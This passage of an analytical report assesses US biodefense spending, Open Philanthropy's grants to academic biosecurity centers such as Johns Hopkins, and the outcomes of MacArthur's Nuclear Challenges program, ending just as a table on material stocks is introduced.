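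The field grew by most measures, including the annual numbers of papers, authors and participating organizations. But authors also left at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in the control field and fits Sommer's prediction. The largest change was in papers per $1 million of research funding, a measure Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security*.

| Microbe | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall in papers per dollar |
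|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research also became more expensive in the control. Dividing by the control's decline in output per dollar leaves a fall of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Security rules probably account for some of this. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance to enter a level 4 laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter a level 3 laboratory, where they trained for level 4. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades.

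Other explanations are at least as plausible for anthrax. Morse, a government scientist who helped design the original rules, points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought. Animal experiments in high containment cost more than bench work, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Vaccine development may produce few papers even when it succeeds. New grants also take years to lead to publications, and newcomers need training. If the rules were the main cause, they should have affected anthrax and Ebola research more equally, since they applied to both. The study is therefore good evidence that the cost per paper rose, but weak evidence about why.

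### Project BioShield and the missing middle

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. Project BioShield was meant to create a market by promising that the government would buy the treatments, and Congress appropriated $5.6 billion for it in advance. Sell and Watson list $3.4 billion of this for 2004–2008 and the remaining $2.2 billion for 2009–2013, but they warn that these allocations do not show when the program spent the money.

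The fund was slow to spend because there was little to buy. Officials first had to establish that an agent was a serious threat and then find a product close enough to completion. Apart from a limited advance, companies were paid only on delivery, so they had to finance years of trials themselves for a product with a single customer. Large companies mostly stayed away, and small ones had trouble raising the money.

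The first big contract showed the weakness of this arrangement. In November 2004 the health department promised VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, about a quarter of the BioShield money available through 2008. The vaccine proved unstable, and in November 2006 regulators stopped a planned trial. The department cancelled the contract on December 19, after VaxGen missed its deadline for starting the trial. The government had bought no doses because VaxGen had delivered none. It had mainly lost two years, and the need for a vaccine was still unmet.

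GAO investigated in 2007 and concluded that the department had awarded the contract too early, that VaxGen had accepted unrealistic risks, and that important regulatory requirements had been unclear at the start. A larger fund would not have solved these problems.

On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA could fund the development work between laboratory research and a finished product, and the law allowed larger payments when a company reached agreed milestones. For several years the government funded BARDA partly from BioShield's reserve, so money set aside for buying products went to developing them.

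About a decade after BioShield began, BARDA had arranged purchases worth more than $2 billion, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*. The program had added 11 products to the national stockpile, and about 80 more were in development. How far it had succeeded was still debated. The stockpiled products are evidence that the money eventually bought something, but most have never been used in the kind of attack they were made for.

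### Did the surge pay off later?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reported that, as of 2017, nobody appeared to have measured how much federal health security spending had reduced the risk of bioterrorism or pandemics. Covid-19 was a partial test of that spending. By 2005, NIAID was using biodefense money to study the SARS coronavirus. Americans received the first Covid-19 vaccines under emergency use authorization, which the BioShield law had created in 2004. In 2020, BARDA could fund vaccines from Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, companies whose work on Zika and Ebola it had already supported.

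The surge would have needed to speed up the Covid-19 response only slightly to repay its cost. At roughly $10 million per life, a typical value in federal analyses, $72 billion corresponds to 7,200 lives, or about two and a half days of American Covid-19 deaths at the January 2021 rate of about 3,000 a day.

It is harder to say how much the surge sped up the response to Covid-19. Pfizer and BioNTech produced the first authorized vaccine without BARDA development money, though they had a large advance order from the government. An NIH center founded before 2001 for HIV research did important work on coronavirus vaccines. BARDA's 2020 awards also drew on new emergency funds, so its earlier budgets had mainly bought experience and working relationships. Those were useful but cost a small fraction of the $72 billion, and other purchases, such as anthrax vaccines and air sensors, did little against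 Covid-19.

The spending is more directly linked to the response to the 2022 mpox outbreak. Between 2001 and 2005 the NIH spent $120 million on scaling up smallpox vaccines made from a weakened virus called MVA. The government later bought one of these vaccines through BioShield. It was approved in 2019 against both smallpox and mpox, and became the main vaccine used in the outbreak, though most of the doses in the national stockpile had expired by the time the outbreak began.

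## How did academic biosecurity centers use Open Philanthropy's grants?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a Baltimore policy center whose staff tracked federal biodefense spending, received at least $53 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2024. This was about a fifth of the roughly $260 million that the funder's biosecurity program had given by March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The center opened in 1998 and spent several years with UPMC, a hospital company in Pittsburgh. It moved to Johns Hopkins University's public health school around the start of 2017 and took the Johns Hopkins name.

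The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studies policy rather than microbes, so the grants paid mostly for people, meetings and publicity. Its first large grant is unusually easy to follow because Open Philanthropy explained it in detail and the center published annual reports for 2017, 2018 and 2019. Much less is documented after that, and the center says on its *Annual Reports* page that it postponed later reports indefinitely because of Covid-19.

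### The plan for $16 million

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant up to then. It made the grant because it saw little recent work on biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe, and few independent groups doing biosecurity policy research of any kind. It also considered the center the leading American think tank in the field, but one that depended heavily on government contracts (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017).

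The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) lists 15 funders and partners, seven of them federal agencies. The center advised Togo and Benin on laboratory safety for one of these agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and wrote guidance for another on how officials should talk to the public about emergency drugs and vaccines. Senior staff spent a lot of time winning and managing such contracts, which left less time for problems that no agency was paying them to study.

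Most of the new money was general operating support, which the center could spend as it saw fit. There was no fixed budget, but Open Philanthropy published a rough plan.

| Planned use | $ million per year | Effect on the center's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing staff from less important contracts | 1.5 | Replaces contract income |
| New staff | 1.0–1.3 | Growth |
| Direct project costs | 1.2–1.5 | Growth |
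| Making up for lost UPMC support | 1.3 | Replaces UPMC's money |
| Total | 5.0–5.6 | |

The center planned to devote about a third of its total funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy expected the center's yearly budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, an increase equal to about a third of the new budget. The center could therefore keep its existing program at roughly its old size and add a new one on the worst pandemics.

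Open Philanthropy's investigation was light for a grant of this size. Its program officer for biosecurity, Jaime Yassif, talked to the center's leaders several times, read material they supplied and consulted other experts. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had not exhaustively reviewed the center's publications or influence on policy.

### Growth, replacement and independence

About 51% of the grant, or $2.7 million of an average $5.3 million a year, was net growth over the previous budget. The rest replaced money from UPMC and from contracts.

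Comparing spending with the center's previous budget may understate the grant's effect, because UPMC's support ended when the center moved. If the center would have moved anyway, its budget without the grant would have fallen to about $4 million, assuming that the original $5.3 million included UPMC's money and that no other donor replaced it. In that case, the grant raised spending by $4 million a year, or 75% of the grant's annual value. If the center moved only because it expected the grant, 51% is the better figure. Public records don't show whether it would have moved without the grant.

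The $1.5 million for staff time added no staff and perhaps no extra hours of work, which normally counts against a grant. It let existing staff move from agency contracts to new projects. This was worth paying for if the new projects were more valuable than the contracts they displaced, and the center's leaders, who chose both, thought they were. The agencies also kept their money, so if they hired someone else to do the contracted work, the field gained new work at Johns Hopkins without losing the old.

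Open Philanthropy also hoped that the center would be more candid if it relied less on government money. The grant probably made more difference by freeing time that the center had spent on federal contracts, because those contracts had not stopped it from criticizing experiments that could make lethal viruses more transmissible. By its own account, the center helped to drive the debate that led the government to pause funding for such research in 2014, when federal contracts were still a major source of its income. Tom Inglesby, the center's director, was still criticizing the government in February 2019, when he and Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, wrote in the *Washington Post* that officials were wrong to approve such experiments in secret.

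The center also continued its government work. It listed nine federal agencies among its funders in 2017 and five in 2018. The drop is partly due to labeling, because the 2018 list names the Defense Department once instead of two of its branches.

The grant left the center financially dependent on Open Philanthropy, which would supply $5.3 million a year, about two-thirds of an $8 million budget. Open Philanthropy also planned to keep advising the center on which projects to choose, partly because it cared more about catastrophic risks than the center did. The center had replaced several government customers with one dominant donor that placed few conditions on its money. This was a clear improvement in the short run, but it left the center vulnerable if the donor lost interest.

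### Staff and output before Covid-19

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's reports don't include financial accounts, so the best evidence of how quickly it used the money is the size of its staff. The figures below come from its *2017 Annual Report* (2017), its *2018 Annual Report* (2018) and Miller (2020), in *Annual Report 2019*. The staff counts include everyone on the published lists except students and outside affiliates.

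| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 | 33 | 36 |
| Peer-reviewed articles by staff | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| Articles per staff member | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Expert interviews for research | 261 | 210 | 349 |
| Projects | 23 active | 34 active or pending | 21 active |
| Media mentions | Over 180 | Over 370 | Over 500 |

The center's staff grew by half in two years. Its own growth rates, 26% in 2018 and 13% in 2019, imply a slightly smaller rise of 42%. Both figures are high for a specialized university group. The 2017 list may include people hired with the grant, in which case the true growth was larger.

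The hires fit the plan fairly well. By 2018 the center had a website designer, two budget specialists, and new senior scholars and analysts. Three of the six student researchers listed in 2018 were on the center's staff list a year later. A public health school gives a policy center a ready supply of junior analysts. Experienced scholars are scarcer, but the center added several.

The center had nine more people in 2018 than in 2017, and 12 more in 2019 than in 2017, which adds up to roughly 21 extra staff years. The grant supplied about $10.7 million over those two years, or about $1 million for every two extra staff years, which seems expensive if the aim was to hire as many people as possible. However, the plan set aside only $2 million to $2.6 million for new staff over two years, or $95,000 to $124,000 per extra staff year. This is cheap for a university, and other income probably covered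 part of the cost.

By these counts, publications grew more slowly than staff. The number of articles fell in 2018, when the center added the most people, and in 2019 it was only 19% above the 2017 level. Some delay was to be expected, because new staff need time to finish their first papers. The 2017 total may also be unusually high. In January of that year, before the grant could have had any effect, the center's scholars published 12 commentaries addressed to the incoming Trump administration. If the center included these in its 2017 total, other articles rose from 24 in 2017 to 43 in 2019, and output per person rose from 1.0 to about 1.2.

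Media mentions nearly tripled, as one would expect from a plan to hire communications staff. They show that journalists found the center useful, but don't show whether officials followed its advice. The reports also don't count the same things each year. The 2017 report gives a figure of 34 meetings and briefings for policymakers, which is closer to the grant's purpose than press coverage, but there is no matching figure for 2018 or 2019.

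### The fellowship

Open Philanthropy began supporting the center a few months before the $16 million grant. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* entry for October 2016 describes a grant of $2.74 million over three years for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time fellowship. Each year about 28 fellows, most of them early in their careers, attend workshops and meetings with senior experts. The program cost about $33,000 per fellow, including events for former fellows.

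The Defense Department had paid for the fellowship's first five years and did not plan to renew its support. The whole grant therefore replaced earlier funding, but the fellowship might have closed without it, so nearly all of the activity it supported might not have happened otherwise.

Open Philanthropy expected the small number of experts to be a "rate-limiting factor" in expanding the field. The fellowship still attracted plenty of applicants. In 2017, more than 120 people applied to the program, which normally takes about 28. By the end of 2019, it had more than 180 alumni in government, companies and universities.

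The fellowship's effect on the fellows is harder to determine. The center did not break down alumni by employer in these reports, and many fellows already worked in biosecurity when they joined. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Yassif was a fellow in 2012, before joining Open Philanthropy. That counts in the program's favor, but it is also a reason to treat the funder's praise with some care.

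### Exercises and policy changes

The center is best known for its tabletop exercises, in which former officials and executives act out their response to an invented crisis. In the scenario for Clade X, held in Washington in May 2018, a fringe group released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people. Susan Brooks, a serving member of Congress, took part. The following month her colleague Greg Walden cited the exercise at a hearing on renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main federal law on public health emergencies. Inglesby had testified on the bill in the Senate.

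Congress renewed the law in 2019. The exercise's contribution is traceable but probably small, since parts of the law were about to expire and Congress had renewed it before. The exercise may have helped hold legislators' attention.

Event 201 took place in New York on October 18, 2019, weeks before doctors in Wuhan identified the first Covid-19 patients. The center ran the exercise with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency, faced a fictional new coronavirus, modeled largely on SARS, that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million within 18 months.

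The scenario's organizers showed good judgment about which threats deserved attention, but they had little time to influence anyone. They published seven recommendations on January 17, 2020, six days before China locked down Wuhan. The recommendations included larger vaccine stockpiles and new manufacturing capacity, which no government could have built in time because both take years.

That autumn, the center also released the Global Health Security Index, which it developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. The index rated 195 countries on their ability to handle epidemics and found that none was fully prepared. That general warning held up better than the ranking, which put the United States first, since the country went on to report more Covid-19 deaths than any other.

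The best candidate for real influence is a less famous project, a proposal for a National Outbreak Science program. The center was drafting it in 2018 because the federal government had no standing group of disease modelers to advise it in an emergency. In 2021 the CDC announced a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics with much the same purpose, and Caitlin Rivers, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins center, became its founding associate director. Rivers and the proposal were both at Johns Hopkins before the pandemic, and the flexible grant had helped pay for the work. However, other modelers also wanted such an agency, and Covid-19 demonstrated the need for it far more forcefully than a think tank could.

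Progress on synthetic DNA is harder to attribute to the center. In April 2019 it held a meeting on the government's outdated guidelines for companies that make DNA to order, which could unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous virus. The government issued new guidelines in 2023. By then several other groups, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had worked on the problem for years.

When Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant, it thought the center's influence had been strong around 2001 but less evident in recent years. It blamed tight funding, dependence on contracts and the government's fading interest in biosecurity. A grant could fix only the first two, but Covid-19 revived the government's interest almost overnight. Inglesby advised the Biden administration on its pandemic response, and in 2024 the center hosted officials from the National Security Council and the Energy Department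 at a seminar for Congress. This access is weak evidence that the grant increased the center's influence, because pandemic experts without Open Philanthropy grants were also in demand.

The grant clearly put more people in place before the emergency. The center entered 2020 with about 36 staff instead of 24, and it could not have recruited and trained the other 12 in a few weeks that spring. Inglesby and Anita Cicero, the deputy director, wrote in late 2020 that this earlier work had allowed them to react quickly. The claim is plausible, but nobody can say how different the American response would have been with a smaller center.

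### From a larger renewal to a smaller one

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in September 2019, several months before the first grant ran out, so the center could keep its staff without a gap. Sources report different amounts for the renewal. The center announced $19.1 million, Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security* gives $19.9 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* entry for 2019, updated in July 2022, gives $20.2 million.

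| Award date | Purpose | Total ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Emerging leaders fellowship | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| January 2017 | Mostly general support | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| September 2019 | The center's work and the fellowship | 20.2 | 6.7 |
| September 2022 | Doctoral program and scholarships | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | The center's work | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| May 2023 | Health Security Scholars, for early-career staff | 0.4 | Term not given |
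| 2024 | Health Security Scholars | 0.1 | Term not given |

The table leaves out a February 2020 grant for degree students and a small 2018 grant. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, a copy of the funder's record, lists the 2018 grant as $127,600 for activities at a synthetic biology conference.

The 2019 renewal raised Open Philanthropy's annual support for the center by about 8%, from the $6.2 million a year provided by the 2017 grant and a separate grant for the fellowship. The renewal was 26% larger than the 2017 grant alone, but it also covered the fellowship. After the large initial increase, Open Philanthropy was paying the center to continue at its new size rather than expand again.

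Open Philanthropy's 2023 award provided $10 million over three years, half the previous yearly rate. Consumer prices had risen by about 18% since the 2019 award, so the purchasing power of the yearly support fell by almost 60%. The grant for the doctoral program, which Good Ventures' *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* dates to September 2022, partly offset this cut by bringing the combined rate to about $4.6 million a year. However, that grant funded student scholarships, not the salaries of policy researchers.

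The brief public description of the 2023 grant does not explain the lower amount. Open Philanthropy had paused many of its longtermist grants in late 2022 after its expected resources fell, and its tighter budget may have reduced the center's grant. The center may also have needed less. The pandemic had brought new money into the field by 2023, and in September Johns Hopkins Hub's *Johns Hopkins researchers play lead roles in epidemic preparedness project* (2023) reported a five-year, $23.5 million award from the CDC. That is $4.7 million a year, more than the $3.4 million a year that Open Philanthropy had cut from its main grant.

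The center's CDC funding was not interchangeable with Open Philanthropy's grants. It was for a project to help communities prepare for epidemics, which the center shared with researchers elsewhere at Johns Hopkins. The center could not simply move the money to work on engineered pandemics or advocacy in Congress. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had paid the center to do less government contract work, but in 2023 a government project was again one of its major sources of income.

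The latest award in the table is the smallest, at $86,981. The 2023 grant was due to end in 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced another grant of similar size to follow it. This is only weak evidence that support has ended, because Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late.

### Georgetown and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security received the same kind of grant for a much smaller team. In February 2018 it was awarded $3.5 million over three years for general support. Good Ventures describes a team of four experts and several support staff, so the grant came to about $290,000 per expert per year. The corresponding figure for Johns Hopkins in 2017 was about $330,000 for each of its 16 scholars, analysts and directors, so the funder supported both centers at a similar rate.

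Two years later Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to extend its support by one year "at the current funding level", according to Longterm Wiki's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security*. As at Johns Hopkins, the first grant brought a big increase and the next one brought almost none. That could mean that both centers had reached a sensible size, or that the funder had decided how much academic policy research it wanted to fund. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now runs its biosecurity program, investigated both renewals.

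The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program worked with Johns Hopkins on the global index and on a 2018 conference about biological attacks by powerful states or groups, but it also tried to build lasting institutions. Its work on screening DNA orders led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a separate organization in Geneva that opened in 2024 and develops screening tools and standards. The field is small, and the same few people often appear as grantmakers, grantees and alumni. Yassif, for example, handled the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant and later led the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program.

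### Had policy centers reached their limit?

Some evidence suggests that the centers had little productive use for more money. The Johns Hopkins center's growth slowed in 2019, its output of articles grew less than its staff, and neither it nor Georgetown received much more money at the first renewal. The amount of useful policy advice a center can give is also limited, because Congress holds only so many hearings on pandemics and a second report on the same gap in preparedness is usually worth less than the first.

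But these are weak signs of a limit on what the center could absorb. It filled its new posts quickly, trained its own analysts, turned away most applicants to its fellowship and took a leading part in a large CDC project just after its main grant had shrunk. Organizations that can't use more money don't usually do these things. Another dollar there may have achieved less than in 2017, but slightly diminishing returns wouldn't justify a cut of half.

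A change in the funder's priorities explains more. Berger describes a plan with four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of disease, detection systems that can find an unknown pathogen, and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. Each is meant to work even against a new microbe. Policy centers can argue for these defenses, but the funder needs engineers, companies and laboratories to design respirators and test air filters.

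*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, a 2026 announcement, warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. If more people can mount an attack, preventing every attempt becomes less realistic, and defenses that work against any pathogen become more valuable.

Biosecurity grants from Coefficient Giving grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2026, so a lack of money can't explain why the center's general support had not returned to its earlier level by then. The funder was looking for different recipients. In its 2026 request for proposals, it asked first for an application of at most 500 words, due on May 11, and promised replies by the end of June. A full investigation would take another one to two months. Coefficient Giving particularly encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete change in the world. This standard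 is easier to meet for an air-disinfection project, which can install working devices, than for a think tank, which often has to point to a law that many people influenced.

Policy work remained eligible, and *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists policy and advocacy as a separate category. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2026), Open Philanthropy had also given $4.6 million in general support in January 2025 to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials who press the government to adopt specific reforms. That grant was larger than the yearly support for Johns Hopkins at the time. It therefore seems unlikely that the funder thought policy organizations had no room for more funding.

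Work on mirror life also suggests that Open Philanthropy still valued persuasion. Mirror bacteria would be built from molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a new nonprofit, brings scientists and policymakers together to discuss how to prevent this. The Johns Hopkins center is also good at convening experts, but the new group has only one narrow problem to work on and no older program to maintain.

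Berger sees a general case for creating organizations in this way. He thinks many of Open Philanthropy's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped start the group. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but it can produce an organization that absorbs much larger sums later. By contrast, Open Philanthropy could commit $16 million to an established center after a few conversations and some reading, because the people, the reputation and most of the projects already existed. But by 2019 it had funded most of the quick growth available there.

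## What did MacArthur's $100 million nuclear program achieve, and why did it end?

The MacArthur Foundation awarded about $100 million between 2014 and 2020 through its Nuclear Challenges program. The program aimed to end worldwide production of the materials that nuclear weapons need and to eliminate existing stocks. Recipients used the money quickly, and some of their proposals influenced national decisions. But countries came no closer to a global agreement, and at the end of 2020 the foundation decided to leave the field after awarding a final $30 million.

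The program's results are easier to examine than those of the academic biosecurity centers, because MacArthur hired outside evaluators and published their report, which was critical. Arms control experts disagree about whether the field, the timing or the goal was to blame for the outcome.

### A global agreement by 2030

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing these materials is usually the hardest part of building one. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and enrichment plants raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants separate it from used fuel. *Nuclear Challenges*, the MacArthur Foundation announcement that launched the program, put the world's stock of both materials at nearly 2,000 tons. Some of this was in existing weapons, and the rest was enough for tens of thousands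 more.

In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) describe the program's theory of change, its account of how the grants would lead to the goal. They worked for ORS Impact, a Seattle consulting firm that had been MacArthur's evaluation partner since November 2017.

Grants would pay for policy proposals, briefings for officials and unofficial talks between rival countries. Officials who understood the dangers better would then defend the "nuclear regime", the treaties, norms and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons. The main treaty is the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the option of nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. MacArthur expected the regime to be stable by 2025, which would allow countries to negotiate an agreement by 2030 to end production and eliminate stockpiles. Meanwhile, other grants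 would help individual countries secure or reduce their own stocks.

The middle of this plan was the most speculative part, because a foundation can fund a proposal or a meeting, but only governments can make a treaty stable.

MacArthur's board approved the program in December 2015, when conditions looked promising. President Obama had started a series of Nuclear Security Summits, and between 2010 and 2016 many countries reduced or gave up their weapons-usable material. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 made the existing agreements look much less secure. In September 2017 the board approved a shift toward defending them, and MacArthur put more money into that effort and dropped a small line of work on security between India and Pakistan.

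The board changed the program's spending more than its plan. MacArthur kept the same methods, five areas of work and expected outcomes, so grants that mainly prevented losses were still expected to lead to a global agreement by 2030.

### Where the money went

From October 2014 to June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants totaling $100.8 million to 88 organizations, or about 40 grants and $17.5 million a year. The average grant was $442,000, and the average organization received two or three grants worth $1.15 million in all. Toma's figure of $15 million a year and Inside Philanthropy's of $20 million probably differ because they count different numbers of years, since $100.8 million is about $14 million a year over seven calendar years and $20 million over five.

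MacArthur awarded the money with little delay. It counted some grants from 2014 and 2015 as part of the program, though it had made them under an older peace and security program before the board approved the new one. Many recipients had worked with the foundation for years. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said his group did not have to reapply every year as long as its work was on track, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Gienapp and colleagues found many weaknesses in the program, but did not find slow spending or a shortage of applicants.

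Only the newer lines of work were slow to start. MacArthur was still designing its grants on American weapons policy in March 2020, and only three organizations had grants aimed at keeping American allies from seeking their own nuclear weapons.

The program was also a modest test of how much money the field could absorb, because funding did not surge as it had in biodefense. MacArthur had made more than 1,700 peace and security grants worth $443 million over the previous three decades, or roughly $14 million a year before adjusting for inflation. That total included work on Asian security, so nuclear funding alone grew by more than the difference between the two yearly figures. Still, Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes*, an article about the launch, described the program as in many respects the same work with a sharper focus.

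Some of the money kept experts in their jobs. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group with a budget of $1.6 million and 11.5 full-time staff, received $400,000 in general support, according to its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. At the group's average cost per employee, that pays for about three jobs. Such a grant adds nobody to the field, but it matters if the group would otherwise have had to let three people go.

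### How the evaluators worked

ORS gathered most of its evidence between May 2019 and June 2020. A methods annex from the MacArthur Foundation (2021) reports 146 interviews: 87 with grantees, 14 with fellows the program had placed in congressional offices, 21 with American and European officials, and 24 with experts who held no grant.

About 70% of the interviews were with people whose work MacArthur funded. According to the annex, they had a reason to overstate their influence because they wanted the support to continue. Officials could provide a check on their accounts, but grantees had suggested most of these officials, and only about half of those identified took part. ORS interviewed no officials from non-Western governments. It also left out two grantees working on relations between the United States and Russia, because MacArthur did not allow contact with organizations based in Russia.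 That part of the program had fewer than five grantees in total.

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 53 of 118 grantees replied to a survey. Only 12 of 35 answered the questions on American weapons policy, too few to judge that work properly.

The evidence on Congress included public records as well as interviews. One contractor analyzed posts from more than 700 official Twitter accounts of members and committees from 2016 to 2019. Another scored each member's votes and co-sponsorships on nuclear bills across six Congresses. These records show legislators' public statements and actions but not the reasons for them.

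ORS acknowledged that it could not cleanly separate the effect of the grants from that of other events. Most of the likely bias favored the grantees, which makes ORS's negative conclusions more credible than its positive ones.

### Proposals, conversations and Congress

ORS found that grantees had built a "reservoir" of credible proposals on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, reducing arsenals and managing nuclear material. Officials said they used this work. One said they had learned enough from grantees' events and publications to understand what different countries meant in treaty meetings.

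Grantees also kept conversations going when governments were barely talking. Diplomats call a meeting "track 2" if only private experts and former officials attend, and "track 1.5" if serving officials join them. MacArthur paid for talks of both kinds on Iran and for track 1.5 talks on North Korea before the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. It also paid for track 2 talks between Americans and Russians, including one requested by a representative of the military command responsible for American nuclear forces. The American government sometimes used unofficial meetings to pass along messages and questions. But ORS found that these talks had not led to more productive official ones.

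From 2017 the program paid for 18 fellows, almost all of whom spent a year in the offices of individual members of Congress. ORS could not tell whether the fellows had changed what their hosts did. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills, but senators who already cared about nuclear policy were probably more likely to want a fellow.

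Less than 1% of public statements by members of Congress between 2016 and 2019 were about nuclear issues. The number of members who discussed these issues regularly online rose from 17 to 27, but most of the 27 took positions contrary to the program's aims. Officials also told ORS that grantees sometimes misjudged what drives legislators' decisions or when advice would be useful in the congressional calendar.

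### Four national policy contributions

ORS singled out four cases in which grantees had contributed to national policy. The largest was the cancellation of an unfinished plant in South Carolina. In 2000 the United States had agreed with Russia to dispose of 34 tons of surplus plutonium, and it planned to turn half of it into reactor fuel at the plant. By 2014 the expected cost of completion had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, with $4 billion already spent. Grantees argued that making the fuel increased the risk of theft and the spread of weapons, and they proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the government closed the project in 2018.

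Cost overruns on this scale would have turned many legislators against the plant anyway, and grantees had opposed it since before Nuclear Challenges began. But $30 billion is about 300 times what MacArthur spent on the whole program, so even a small contribution to the decision could have been worth a lot. The government saved less than $30 billion, because it still had to dispose of the plutonium another way. Congress later provided money to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

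The second case concerned the American navy, whose submarines run on highly enriched uranium, the country's largest use of this material outside weapons. Grantees argued for low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to misuse and already used in French naval reactors. Congress provided $5 million a year for research on such fuel from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had influenced the decision. The navy resisted the idea, and developing a new submarine reactor would require far more than this research funding.

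The best evidence of the program's influence comes from Japan. The country had a large stock of plutonium and, after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, few working reactors to use it in. In 2015 one grantee noticed that Japan and the United States could renegotiate their nuclear cooperation agreement in 2018, and began pressing officials in both countries to reduce the stock. In July 2018 the Japanese government publicly recognized for the first time that it needed to reduce it. Japan's atomic energy commission then issued a policy that included some of the grantee's specific recommendations, and former American officials confirmed the grantee's role. However, the policy was a statement of intent, and Japan still planned to reprocess more fuel.

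In the smallest case, a grantee worked with Finland's nuclear regulator on a tamper-resistant digital record of used fuel in underground storage. The system was still being piloted in 2020.

In the clearest of these cases, a government already had a decision to make, and a grantee was ready with expertise and a specific proposal. ORS found that grantees were good at using such openings but could rarely create them.

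### Slowing a decline

ORS classified the program's gains by their effect on the existing trend, using a scheme from Liz Ruedy of the Democracy Fund, an American foundation.

| Kind of gain | Effect on the trend | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative | Makes a decline slower or less severe | Helping European governments keep the 2015 Iran nuclear deal alive after the United States left it in 2018 |
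| Stabilizing | Holds the line | Helping senators block sanctions bills that threatened the Iran deal |
| Transformative | Turns the trend in a positive direction | A global agreement to end production, which the program did not achieve |

Grants that only slow a decline can look like failures. If a treaty would have collapsed in one year and grantees help it last three, someone looking in the fourth year sees only the collapse. One grantee said that MacArthur and others had stepped in on Iran because they preferred the deal to die slowly rather than at once. Extra years can be valuable if they delay a crisis or if a friendlier government takes office in the meantime. But it is hard to prove that grants added those years, because nobody can observe how fast the decline would have been without them.

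Most of the results ORS found on treaties and diplomacy were palliative. This was partly by design, since MacArthur aimed only to slow, stop or prevent a decline in six of its plan's ten parts. But the overall goal was transformative, and ORS could not see how success in limiting decline would lead to a new global agreement.

### No line of sight

ORS asked whether the program had a "line of sight" to its goals, meaning that progress so far made the later outcomes clearly likely. It concluded that the program had no line of sight to a stable regime by 2025 unless both the political landscape and the strategy changed, and none to an agreement by 2030.

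MacArthur had chosen four signs of a stable regime. Two were met, as no new country had acquired nuclear weapons and the number of weapons had not risen significantly, but ORS could not link either fact to the grants. The other two were getting worse, as treaties were eroding and policymakers were losing confidence in the regime's stability. The United States had left the Iran deal and a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, and was leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory. ORS judged the regime considerably weaker than when the program began.

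Grantees had also advised a United Nations group on a treaty to ban further production of material for nuclear weapons, but progress stalled. ORS doubted that grantees could do much about the causes, which included distrust between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

The world's stocks of material barely changed, as the totals that ORS collected show.

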